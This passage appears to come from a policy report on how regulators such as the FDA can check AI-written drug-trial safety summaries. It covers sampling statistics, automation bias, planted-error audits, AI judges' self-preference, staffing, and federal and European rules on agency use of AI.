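A few studies have tested checkers on trials and medical literature. Williams scored his trial summaries with DeBERTa-v3-small, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Its support scores had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims. Williams attributes this to the fact that a plausible invention doesn't contradict the trial record, but a good checker should still label it "not addressed". Another possible reason is that the model gave most sentences low scores, with averages of 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, which left little room to separate good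 ones from bad. The set of ratings is small, so this is weak evidence against current LLM judges, but it shows why an agency should test a checker before relying on it.

The results from Jung and colleagues are more encouraging. Two doctors and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether systematic reviews supported, contradicted or did not address 129 facts from AI-written conclusions. The doctors agreed with each other on 69% of the facts and with the model on 70%, on average. All three also checked whether 119 facts from the reviews' own conclusions appeared in the AI versions, and here the doctors agreed with each other 83% of the time and with the model 85%. The model therefore did about as well as a second doctor, though the doctors disagreed with each other on nearly a third of the facts when judging support. The check for missing facts also relied on expert-written conclusions, which a drug reviewer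 doesn't have.

No published study seems to have measured how often a checker notices a missing harm in a summary of a full trial report.

### When the checker resembles the writer

Suppose the model that wrote the summary took the 3 liver injuries from the placebo column because the table's headings were unclear. If the same model checks the claim, it may misread the headings again and find the claim supported. A model from another company is a better checker but not an independent one, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared most of their errors when they extracted data from the same articles.

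*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested how well a second model corrects a first model that has seen misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority. When the first model was Qwen2.5-72B, a second model from the same family raised accuracy on the authority cue from 66.5% to 74%. Pairing models from different families worked better on three of the four kinds of cue.

Judges also tend to favor their own writing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The preference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It persisted when the team removed the scoring criteria, and showing the names reduced it slightly. Because every model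 ranked the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Physicians have not finished ranking the answers, so it is unclear which judges come closest to expert opinion.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this preference, while *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect for any of three families. Ansari and colleagues found a preference of 1.27 places, but this figure includes each model's preference for its own answers.

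Self-preference may matter less when a judge checks single claims, because deciding whether a table supports a number leaves less room for taste than deciding which answer is best. In the ranking study, the preference did not always extend to scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Answers also ranked 1.31 places higher for each doubling of length. An agency that asks a judge for an overall grade may therefore reward padding or a familiar style.

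Changing the model family doesn't solve the problem with omissions. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight designs with a Gemini model, it rated the flawed note lower 95% to 96% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 55% to 68% of the time when content had been omitted.

### Dividing the work

Ordinary code doesn't share a language model's tendencies, and it gives the same answer every time. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026), written by statisticians at two drug companies, describes PROVE, a system in which code does all the arithmetic. The code recomputes percentages, compares denominators across tables and checks that no subcategory of adverse events has more patients than the category above it. An LLM only matches labels, such as when two tables use different names for the same outcome.

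The team planted 15 errors in each of ten simulated cancer trials. The code found every error when the tables used the labels it expected. With other labels, versions without an LLM found 53% to 59% of the errors, and the version with an LLM found 99%. Seven statisticians, working without AI for 15 minutes to an hour, found 47%. The 99% overestimates performance on real reports, because the code had a rule for every kind of planted error. The versions without an LLM probably missed most of the remaining errors because they didn't recognize the labels and so never ran the relevant check. A checker should list every number it could not match, so that a person can look it up.

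For a summary like the one of drug X, the evidence supports roughly this division:

| Check | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist, with the right title and authors? | Can do it | Looks up references without a match |
| Are exact quotes in the source? | Can do it | Looks at failures |
| Are percentages, ratios and intervals consistent? | Can do it | Looks at failures |
| Does the number match the table? | Can do it once the labels match | Looks up unmatched numbers and confirms that it is the right table |
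| Does the source support the claim? | Can only prioritize | Reads the source for flagged claims and any that could change the decision |
| Is the wording too certain or too broad? | Can only prioritize | Compares it with the trial's population and results |
| Is a harm missing? | Can check a list against the summary | Makes or approves the list and reads the safety tables |
| Which event terms belong together, and does the benefit justify the harm? | Can suggest groups of terms | Decides |

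The list of harms should not come from the model that wrote the summary. If that model missed the liver injuries when writing the summary, it may also leave them off the list, and then the checker won't flag the omission.

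## Deciding how much to check and keeping human checkers alert

Software can narrow down what a reviewer has to look up, but the reviewer still has to decide how many of the 400 claims about drug X to check. Checking them all would take most of a working day if every claim had a good pointer, and could take a week without pointers. A reviewer with a deadline will probably want to check a sample.

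### How many claims to check

If the reviewer looks up 60 of the 400 claims at random and only one claim is wrong, the probability of missing it is 340/400, or 85%. If more claims are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is 340/400 × 339/399 × 338/398 × …, with one factor for each wrong claim.

| Wrong claims among the 400 | Probability that a check of 60 finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
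| 4 | 52% |
| 12 | 14% |
| 20 | 4% |

A reviewer can therefore use a random check to find out whether a summary is full of errors, but will most likely miss a single error, such as a wrong number of liver injuries.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 5% of a tool's claims were wrong, 60 claims in a row would still all be correct about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Finding no errors in 60 therefore shows, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 5%, and this summary could still contain 18 wrong claims. It takes 299 clean checks to show that a tool's error rate is below 1%. A quick way to estimate the number is to divide 3 by the rate. (For this one summary, 211 clean checks would be enough to rule out four or more errors, because they cover more than half of it.)

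The same formula helps determine when people can stop checking altogether. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes 600. Checking then saves time overall if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and showing that the rate is lower takes 352 clean drafts. If a missed error in a safety summary took 1,000 hours of work to deal with, leaving aside any harm to patients, the threshold would be about 0.008%. An agency would need about 36,000 clean summaries to show that its tool's error rate was below that threshold, and would probably have changed the model long before collecting that many.

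The reviewer should therefore check every decision-critical claim and sample the rest. A claim is decision-critical if an error in it could change the recommendation, the label or a question to the company. This includes every claim about the main trial's safety results, which already need a full check under the risk grading. If 80 of the 400 claims are critical, for example, the reviewer would check all 80 and a random 60 of the other 320, or 140 in total. Software should draw the sample, because people tend to pick claims that look odd or are easy to find. If a sampled claim is wrong, the reviewer should also check the other claims from the same table, because the model may have misread the same column throughout.

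Reviewers also miss errors in claims they check. If 12 of the 400 claims are wrong and a reviewer checks all 400 but catches only 80% of the errors, 2.4 errors will remain on average. The probability of catching all 12 is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A second checker who also caught 80%, independently of the first, would leave about 0.5 errors on average, though in practice two people tend to overlook some of the same things. In a random check of 60 claims, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 21% chance of finding none of the 12, compared with 14% for a reviewer who catches every error in the claims checked.

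### When to reject the whole summary

A reviewer who finds two wrong claims in the sample may want to correct them and move on. But two errors in 60 suggest about nine more among the 260 claims that nobody has checked. A reasonable rule for drug X would be to reject the whole summary in any of these cases:

- A cited work does not exist, or a quotation is not in its source.
- The summary omits a serious harm or misstates the main result in a way that could change the decision.
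- The random sample contains two or more wrong claims.

The limit of two is a compromise. The reviewer will reject the summary 9% of the time if three of the 320 less important claims are wrong, and 84% of the time if 16 (5%) are wrong. With a limit of one, the reviewer would reject almost half of the summaries with only three wrong claims.

After a rejection, the reviewer should find the cause, such as a missing supplement or a vague instruction, and fix it before generating a new summary. The reviewer should then check every critical claim in the new version and draw a new sample. Generating summaries until one passes is a mistake, because a flawed one can pass by chance. If every version has 16 wrong claims among the 320, each has a 16% chance of passing the sample check, and the chance that at least one of five passes is about 59%. After a second rejection, writing the summary by hand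 is probably better.

The rule works only if the reviewer has decided beforehand what counts as wrong. *One note in three* audited notes written by AI scribes and found a verified failure in between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. With the same model and evidence, changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. For drug X, the reviewer could ignore spelling and count a claim as wrong if correcting it would change a number, the population, the direction of an effect or its certainty.

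### How accurate is accurate enough?

Systematic reviewers have not agreed on how accurate AI-assisted work has to be. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) drew 92 responses to questions open to anyone interested in the subject. Respondents expected data extraction with AI to be about 95% accurate and risk-of-bias ratings to be about 90% accurate. For literature searches, they held AI to about the same standard as people. They supported using AI as long as no error affected a review's findings or conclusions. Some found the questions confusing, including the terms "precision" and "recall", so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. Flemyng presented them as a starting point for setting benchmarks.

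Data extraction often falls short of 95% accuracy even without AI. In the six ongoing reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, accuracy was 91% with AI and 89% without. If reviewers required 95% only of AI-assisted work, they would have to reject a process that did slightly better than the one it replaced. This is a good argument for judging AI-assisted work against the accuracy people achieve without AI.

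But an average doesn't show which errors remain. An accuracy of 95% leaves 20 wrong claims in 400, and an error about a drug's effects on the liver matters much more than one about a trial site's address. In the six reviews, 2.5% of the items had major errors even after a person verified the AI's work. At that rate, a summary with 400 claims would have ten with major errors. The two processes also agreed on only 77.2% of items, so their similar averages don't mean that they made the same mistakes.

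For a drug review, the respondents' condition that no error should affect the conclusions is more useful than a percentage limit on errors. The reviewer of drug X can apply it by allowing no errors in the 80 critical claims and a small error rate in the rest.

### How readily people accept AI output

These calculations assume that the checker compares each claim with its source. Checkers may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how many planted errors a regulator's staff catch in an AI summary of a drug trial. The closest evidence comes from medicine.

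*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians with unaltered recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the group given errors scored only about 62% on the other three. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so physicians in this group who never saw the errors may have raised its average. The trial had no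 untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped, but the training clearly wasn't enough.

Citations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

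These numbers are small, and the physicians judged which citations were supportive, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the pointers that make a summary quicker to check could also mislead reviewers. A reference to a real table next to a wrong claim may reassure a reviewer who only glances at the table.

Automation bias predates LLMs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most current tools are wrong less than 30% of the time, but a more reliable tool may give people more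 reason to stop checking.

Some evidence is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics, where physicians wrote almost indistinguishable notes with and without the chatbot's help. This suggests that those who had its help did not simply copy its assessments, but the comparison did not test whether they would notice a mistake. Human checking can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

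### Extracting first

The most promising remedy is for the reviewer to extract the critical figures before opening the summary. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), for example, had people extract all the comparisons by hand before GPT-4 checked them against the papers. A person then settled the disagreements. The team chose this order to avoid automation bias.

Two recent studies disagree on how much it matters whether people see an AI's answer before or after forming their own. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help, and both groups deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports that 70 clinicians scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when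 they did, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better.

The task probably explains much of this disagreement. The AI in the second trial scored at least as well on its own as the clinicians did with its help, and the researchers had not planted errors in its answers, so deferring to it was a good strategy on average. But a checker's job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong, which deferring to it cannot do. Extracting first offers only partial protection. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians who abandoned correct answers had already written them down. When the reviewer's figure differs from the summary's, the reviewer should go back to the table rather than decide which figure looks more plausible.

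The reviewer should also avoid showing the model the figures they have extracted. Everett and colleagues found that when clinicians first gave the AI their own three diagnoses, all three appeared in the list it was meant to produce independently in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A model given the reviewer's figures may repeat the reviewer's mistakes and appear to confirm them.

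Human corrections can also make a summary worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in JAMA, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. A simple safeguard is to require every correction, like every claim, to cite a document, page and table.

### Measuring attention with planted errors

If a checker reports no errors, either the summary is good or the checker wasn't paying attention. An agency can find out which by planting known errors in a copy of the summary. A colleague changes some correct claims, deletes others, and keeps a list. The checker reviews the copy without knowing where the changes are, and the colleague then restores the original text.

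Suppose the colleague plants ten errors in the summary of drug X, and the reviewer finds eight of them along with nine real ones. The estimated detection rate is 80%, so there were probably about 11 real errors (9 / 0.8), and about two remain. One summary gives only a rough estimate, because finding eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. If checkers found 80 of 100 errors planted across several summaries, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

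*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) used this method to test an LLM as a checker. The researchers entered wrong publication dates, gave every document the same objective, swapped two columns and two rows, and inserted unrelated text. The LLM caught one of ten wrong dates, none of seven wrong objectives, one of four unrelated passages and none of the 40 cells affected by the swaps. It also cited page numbers to confirm some of the wrong entries. The same kinds of error, along with deleted harms, would be useful for testing human checkers.

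Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as they seem to have been for the LLM judges of clinical notes, so the measured detection rate may be too high. The method also takes a colleague's time, and a planted error that someone forgets to remove could do serious damage. An agency could limit that risk by using summaries of drugs it has already decided on, but a test on old summaries is weaker evidence of how carefully people check under a real deadline.

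Knowing that a text contains errors may make people check it more carefully. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people, having them check short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When a reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they actually were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment would be easy to repeat with agency staff. In the meantime, an agency could tell its reviewers how often its tool has been wrong.

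### Rotation, interfaces and time

There is less evidence for rotating checkers. Someone who has seen a tool get 50 summaries right may stop expecting mistakes, as the radiologists perhaps did after ten correct suggestions. A newcomer has not built up that trust, but knows less about the drug and is less likely to notice an odd figure. A drug's review team could get some of both advantages by having its statistician and physician swap some of the claims they check. No trial seems to have tested this.

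Better software may make checking faster without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was about the same. Checkers' confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch.

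The agency also has to set aside time for checking when it plans the review. If reviewers check only in the time left before the deadline, the 80 critical claims will compete with other late work for their attention. The reviewer could record the planned number of lookups and hours at the start, and the actual figures at the end. A supervisor would then see when someone had recorded an implausibly fast check, such as 140 claims in ten minutes.

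### Staff losses and loss of skill

The FDA has fewer people to do this work than it used to. It laid off about 3,500 employees in April 2025, including staff involved in drug review, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. The agency began rehiring some in May, but the president's 2026 budget proposed removing another 1,940 staff salaries. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, November 2026) reported that the agency was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions but still had more than 1,000 vacancies. A lawyer told Bilodeau that the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

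Vacancies make AI summaries more attractive and careful checking less likely, because reviewers covering for missing colleagues have less time to read and check. The FDA's target dates stay the same when a team loses its statistician. FDA officials have promised that human experts verify the output, but they can keep that promise only if there are enough experts with enough time. When a team is short of people, it would be safer to limit AI to fewer tasks, such as finding documents, than to check the safety summary less thoroughly.

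Loss of skill is a slower problem. Reviewers learn what a suspicious table looks like by reading many tables, and those who mostly read summaries will get less practice. This concern is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in drug reviewers. There is better evidence that experience protects against automation bias. In the study that Columbia DBMI describes, experienced physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more likely to follow it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for more advanced trainees, though with only 20 radiology residents.

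Less experienced people may also be unable to tell when an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. It made 65 more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. An agency that hires many new reviewers at once should therefore have them write some summaries without AI, starting with the safety tables. This takes time, but in ten years the agency will need people who can check the tools.

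### Does the time saved survive the checking?

The largest reported savings usually exclude the time people spend checking the AI's output. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, two people took about 32 hours to extract the data and an AI took three and a half, which is 89% less time. But the AI's output was only 92% accurate, and the three and a half hours don't include correcting it. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of an LLM's checks of application forms needed no human intervention. Those checks were either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit, but the researchers knew this only because they had evaluated them. An official who has 7,000 results and doesn't know which 24% need attention may still have to look at most of them.

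AI saves less time when researchers count the time spent checking its work, but it often still saves some. Gartlehner and colleagues found a median saving of 41 minutes per study, or about a third. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot with two researchers in which AI assistance cut the time per item from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds, or 27%, and raised accuracy from 80% to 85%. Lijo notes that OpenAI announced models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert had reviewed the output and redone what failed, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

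People's impressions of how much time AI saves are unreliable. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings from AI-drafted replies to patients, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their workload. Despite Makary's example of a task cut from days to minutes, some FDA employees said in Elsa's first weeks that the tool had not saved them much time, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*.

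Suppose writing the summary of drug X by hand takes two working days, or 16 hours. The table shows how long the AI-assisted version would take, including three hours to extract the critical figures and list the harms.

| Claims checked | One minute per claim | Six minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 140 (80 critical and 60 sampled) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| All 400 | 9 hours 40 minutes | 43 hours |

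An AI-written summary can still save time when every claim is checked, if each claim has a good pointer. But if each lookup takes six minutes, as it did for the doctors who compared facts with systematic reviews, even the partial check takes longer than writing the summary by hand. To save time, an agency should therefore improve the pointers before it reduces the number of claims to check.

Skipping the check would save more hours but let more errors through. To compare the two, Lijo divides the time saved per document by the additional errors per document, which gives the hours saved for each additional error. If skipping the check saved ten hours per summary and let through one more serious error in every 100 summaries, the agency would save time overall only if correcting such an error took less than 1,000 hours. If the error was a missing liver warning, the agency would have to investigate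 the injuries, change the label and inform doctors, and some patients might already have died.

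## What agencies and review bodies require now

An FDA reviewer who skipped the check to save those ten hours would probably break no published rule about AI summaries. The duties that clearly apply are older and more general: the agency must give reasons for its decision, the reasons must fit the evidence, and the authors must sign their reviews. The newer documents address AI, but most only call for human oversight without explaining what the human should do.

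The documents also differ in how binding they are. Statutes and regulations are law, and courts can enforce them. Policy binds an agency's staff, or the authors who publish with an organization, but outsiders usually can't enforce it. Advice isn't binding, although a company that ignores an agency's advice takes a risk.

### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main American law on how agencies make decisions, allows courts to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or capricious. Courts normally judge the agency by the reasons it gave at the time and the documents it had before it. In 1983 the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if its explanation contradicts its own evidence.

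Suppose an AI summary omits signs of liver damage found in a trial of drug X, and the FDA approves the drug after stating in its written review that the trial showed none. A court could overturn the approval because the study report in the agency's files contradicts that statement, whether or not an LLM caused the error. In Hennepin County v. HHS, the judge similarly ruled on the department's reasoning without finding that the department had used AI.

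Courts review an FDA decision only if someone sues. If the FDA refuses an application, the company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a court. People who object to an approval must show that it injures them, which is often difficult. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors and groups who brought it had not shown such an injury. An AI summary that invents a harm is therefore probably more likely to end up in court than one that omits a harm, although the omission is usually more dangerous for patients.

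An FDA regulation also requires staff to keep a file on every significant decision, with the evaluations and reviews behind it, and authors must sign and date what they write. A separate law requires the FDA to publish its review documents, including an account of important disagreements within the review team, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient.

Both laws predate LLMs, and neither mentions AI. If Elsa drafted the safety section and the reviewer signed it, the published review could look the same as if the reviewer had written it. It is also unclear whether the reviewer has to keep an audit trail, a stored record of sources, instructions, model version, output, checks and corrections. An AI summary might count as one of the evaluations that belong in the file, or as a working draft. Federal records rules let staff delete many drafts once a final version exists.

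### What the FDA has told its staff

The FDA has said little publicly about checking. When it added the optional agentic functions in December 2025, it said their built-in guidelines included human oversight. It later promised that FDA experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and output. This is probably a general assurance, because verifying everything would take more work than most of the checks described so far and would probably use up the time Elsa saves. No internal procedure that tells reviewers how to verify a summary seems to be public.

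According to RAPS, Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that staff had received training and guidance, that pop-up messages told them to verify Elsa's output, and that Elsa had to give citations when working on documents. He also trusted reviewers to notice mistakes, saying "they know when something's coming up that's not right". The experiments on automation bias give little support for that confidence. A pop-up message may remind reviewers to check the output, but it doesn't help them decide which claims to look up.

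The FDA also has an internal governance framework. According to Turow, it includes the REN Bench tests and software that controls which centers' data an employee can use. Neither the tests nor the software checks individual summaries.

One FDA pilot comes closer to a real verification method. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance, pilots* describes experienced users testing prompts for pediatric study plans against earlier reviews, while staff used the AI's output alongside the traditional review. Reviewers who still do the work themselves can compare the output with their own independent findings. But the article appears to be a machine-written summary of a meeting, so it is weak evidence of what the FDA does.

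It is also uncertain how much these statements bind anyone. According to BioPharma Dive, Kyle Diamantas confirmed after Makary left that the former commissioner's informal statements were not official policy. Diamantas was probably referring more to Makary's announcements to industry than to Elsa, but a promise in a press release is not a written procedure either. Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, told the same outlet that the agency was still not open enough about its own use of AI. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas has now resigned too, effective 4 December, and that Sara Brenner is to replace him as acting commissioner.

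### The "high-impact" category

The most detailed federal policy on agencies' own use of AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget numbered M-25-21. It binds the FDA but gives the public no rights, so a patient or company can't sue an agency for ignoring it.

The strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on human health and safety, civil rights or a few other interests. For each such use, the agency has to do seven things:

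1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects how staff will really use it.
2. Write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI, and have an official sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI's performance, with periodic human review.
4. Train the people who use it to interpret its output.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases".
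6. Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not meet them. A requirement can be waived if it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

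These requirements would improve the checking of AI summaries in some ways. For example, an agency must reassess a high-impact use after a significant modification, and Elsa's switch from Claude to Gemini would probably have counted as one. But the memorandum does not define suitable oversight, so an agency could meet all seven requirements without anyone comparing a particular summary with its sources.

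Whether a review summary is high-impact is also debatable. An approval clearly has legal effects and affects people's health, so the answer depends on whether the summary is "a principal basis" for it. The FDA could argue that it isn't, because the reviewers read the submission, the statistician reanalyses the data, and a senior official decides. A note in the memorandum supports this view by allowing AI to be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision.

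There are also good arguments for treating AI-written summaries as high-impact. The memorandum refers to "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. Human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact if they are a principal basis for a decision. The list does not mention product approvals, but it includes translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. A bad summary of a safety table can distort the evidence at least as much as a bad translation.

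The answer depends on how much the reviewer relies on the summary, as with model influence in the FDA's credibility framework. However, an agency classifies its uses of AI before anyone knows how a particular reviewer will work. The memorandum's description of AI risks includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the seven requirements do not cover it.

HHS has read the "high-impact" category narrowly. The latest edition of its yearly inventory listed nearly 450 AI uses, only two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Neither was at the FDA. By comparison, 23% of AI uses at the Department of Homeland Security and 36% at the Justice Department were high-impact.

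HHS also decided that 13 uses it had presumed to be high-impact did not qualify. One is a tool that extracts information from notices about children the authorities have separated from their parents. HHS reasoned that the tool only extracts key data points and that its output is not a principal basis for a decision. The same argument would exempt a tool that extracts cases of liver injury from a study report.

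Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the phrase as a workaround, and complained about its two-sentence justification. FedScoop could not establish that HHS had misclassified anything, and NASA reported only one high-impact use among 425. But outsiders can't judge the exemptions from two sentences, even though HHS's December 2025 AI strategy promises "transparent risk-management practices".

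For summaries outside the category, the main safeguard is the memorandum's separate requirement that every agency write a policy on generative AI by late December 2025, with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". Each agency decides what to include, and the memorandum does not require it to publish the policy.

### How chatbots escaped the category at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, classifies 59% of its AI inventory as high-impact, a far larger share than HHS does. But it did not classify two widely used chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as high-impact, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Both are general-purpose assistants that staff may use with patients' information.

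The inspectors examined 135 chatbot prompts that VA staff had shared with one another. Seventy-nine were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarizing. The VA was also piloting an AI scribe that drafts notes from recorded visits, and had classified it as high-impact. Staff were therefore using the chatbots for much the same work without the scribe's safeguards, such as testing before deployment. The prompts don't show how common this was, and the VA had no way to measure clinical use of the chatbots.

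VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text instead of finding existing pages. One leader defended the light supervision by citing federal guidance to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That defense had some basis, since the memorandum that created the high-impact category also tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

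The VA seems to have mistakenly classified tools by their general purpose instead of by how staff used them. The FDA could make the same mistake with Elsa, which can find an old guideline in one chat and summarize a pivotal trial in the next.

The inspectors also searched the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. None of the reports mentioned AI. This is poor evidence that the chatbots caused no harm, because the VA did not label AI-written records and so could not trace an error to a chatbot. The inspectors did not describe any case of harm.

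The inspectors had used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents, and they describe how in an appendix. Colleagues reviewed and tested the prompts, the team compared the output with the source material, and the report cites only original sources. The inspectors disclosed their use and checked the output even though they decided that the use was not high-impact, on the grounds that AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. HHS makes the same argument for its exemptions.

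The VA fully accepted two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, to define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed. It plans to finish guidance by April 2027 on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse.

### Europe and Britain

EMA and the heads of the national medicines agencies published advisory principles for their staff's use of LLMs in September 2024. Under these principles, staff should protect confidential data, think critically about the output and cross-check it, keep learning about the tools, and know where to report problems. The agencies should decide which uses to allow, train their staff and monitor the risks.

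"Cross-check" is more specific than "oversee", but it does not specify what to check the output against or how much of it to check. A reviewer who asked a second model to confirm the summary of drug X could claim to have cross-checked it, even though the two models may share most of their errors.

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. These are also advisory and mainly concern the AI that companies use to produce evidence. Under the principles, companies should define what the AI is for, match their testing to the risk, document their data and keep monitoring performance. The approach resembles the FDA's draft credibility framework, and neither was designed for summaries that assessors produce with AI.

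European law, like US law, requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and EMA publishes an assessment report for each medicine it recommends. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and border control, but not the assessment of medicines.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the health service in England should pay for a treatment. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* describes NICE's 2024 position statement on AI in submitted evidence as cautious and concerned with transparency and rigor. NICE expects companies to declare their use of AI, justify the method, and keep a capable and informed person involved. The statement is advisory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because NICE can question evidence it doesn't trust. It does not cover summaries that an agency's own staff generate.

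Government policy also requires British departments and many of their agencies to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The phrase "significantly influence" is about as open to interpretation as "a principal basis".

### The joint statement for systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers have gone further on disclosure. In November 2025, four organizations that publish systematic reviews issued a joint position. They were Cochrane (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health research) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the four expect of their authors, so it works as policy for those authors.

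Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor of their review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must disclose any use of AI to make or suggest judgments, including choosing studies, extracting data, rating the risk of bias or the certainty of evidence, and drafting text on the overall strength of the evidence. They generally don't have to disclose help with spelling or grammar. If the summary of drug X were part of such a review, they would have to disclose the AI for several of these reasons.

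The disclosure should include:

- the name and version of each tool, and the date of use
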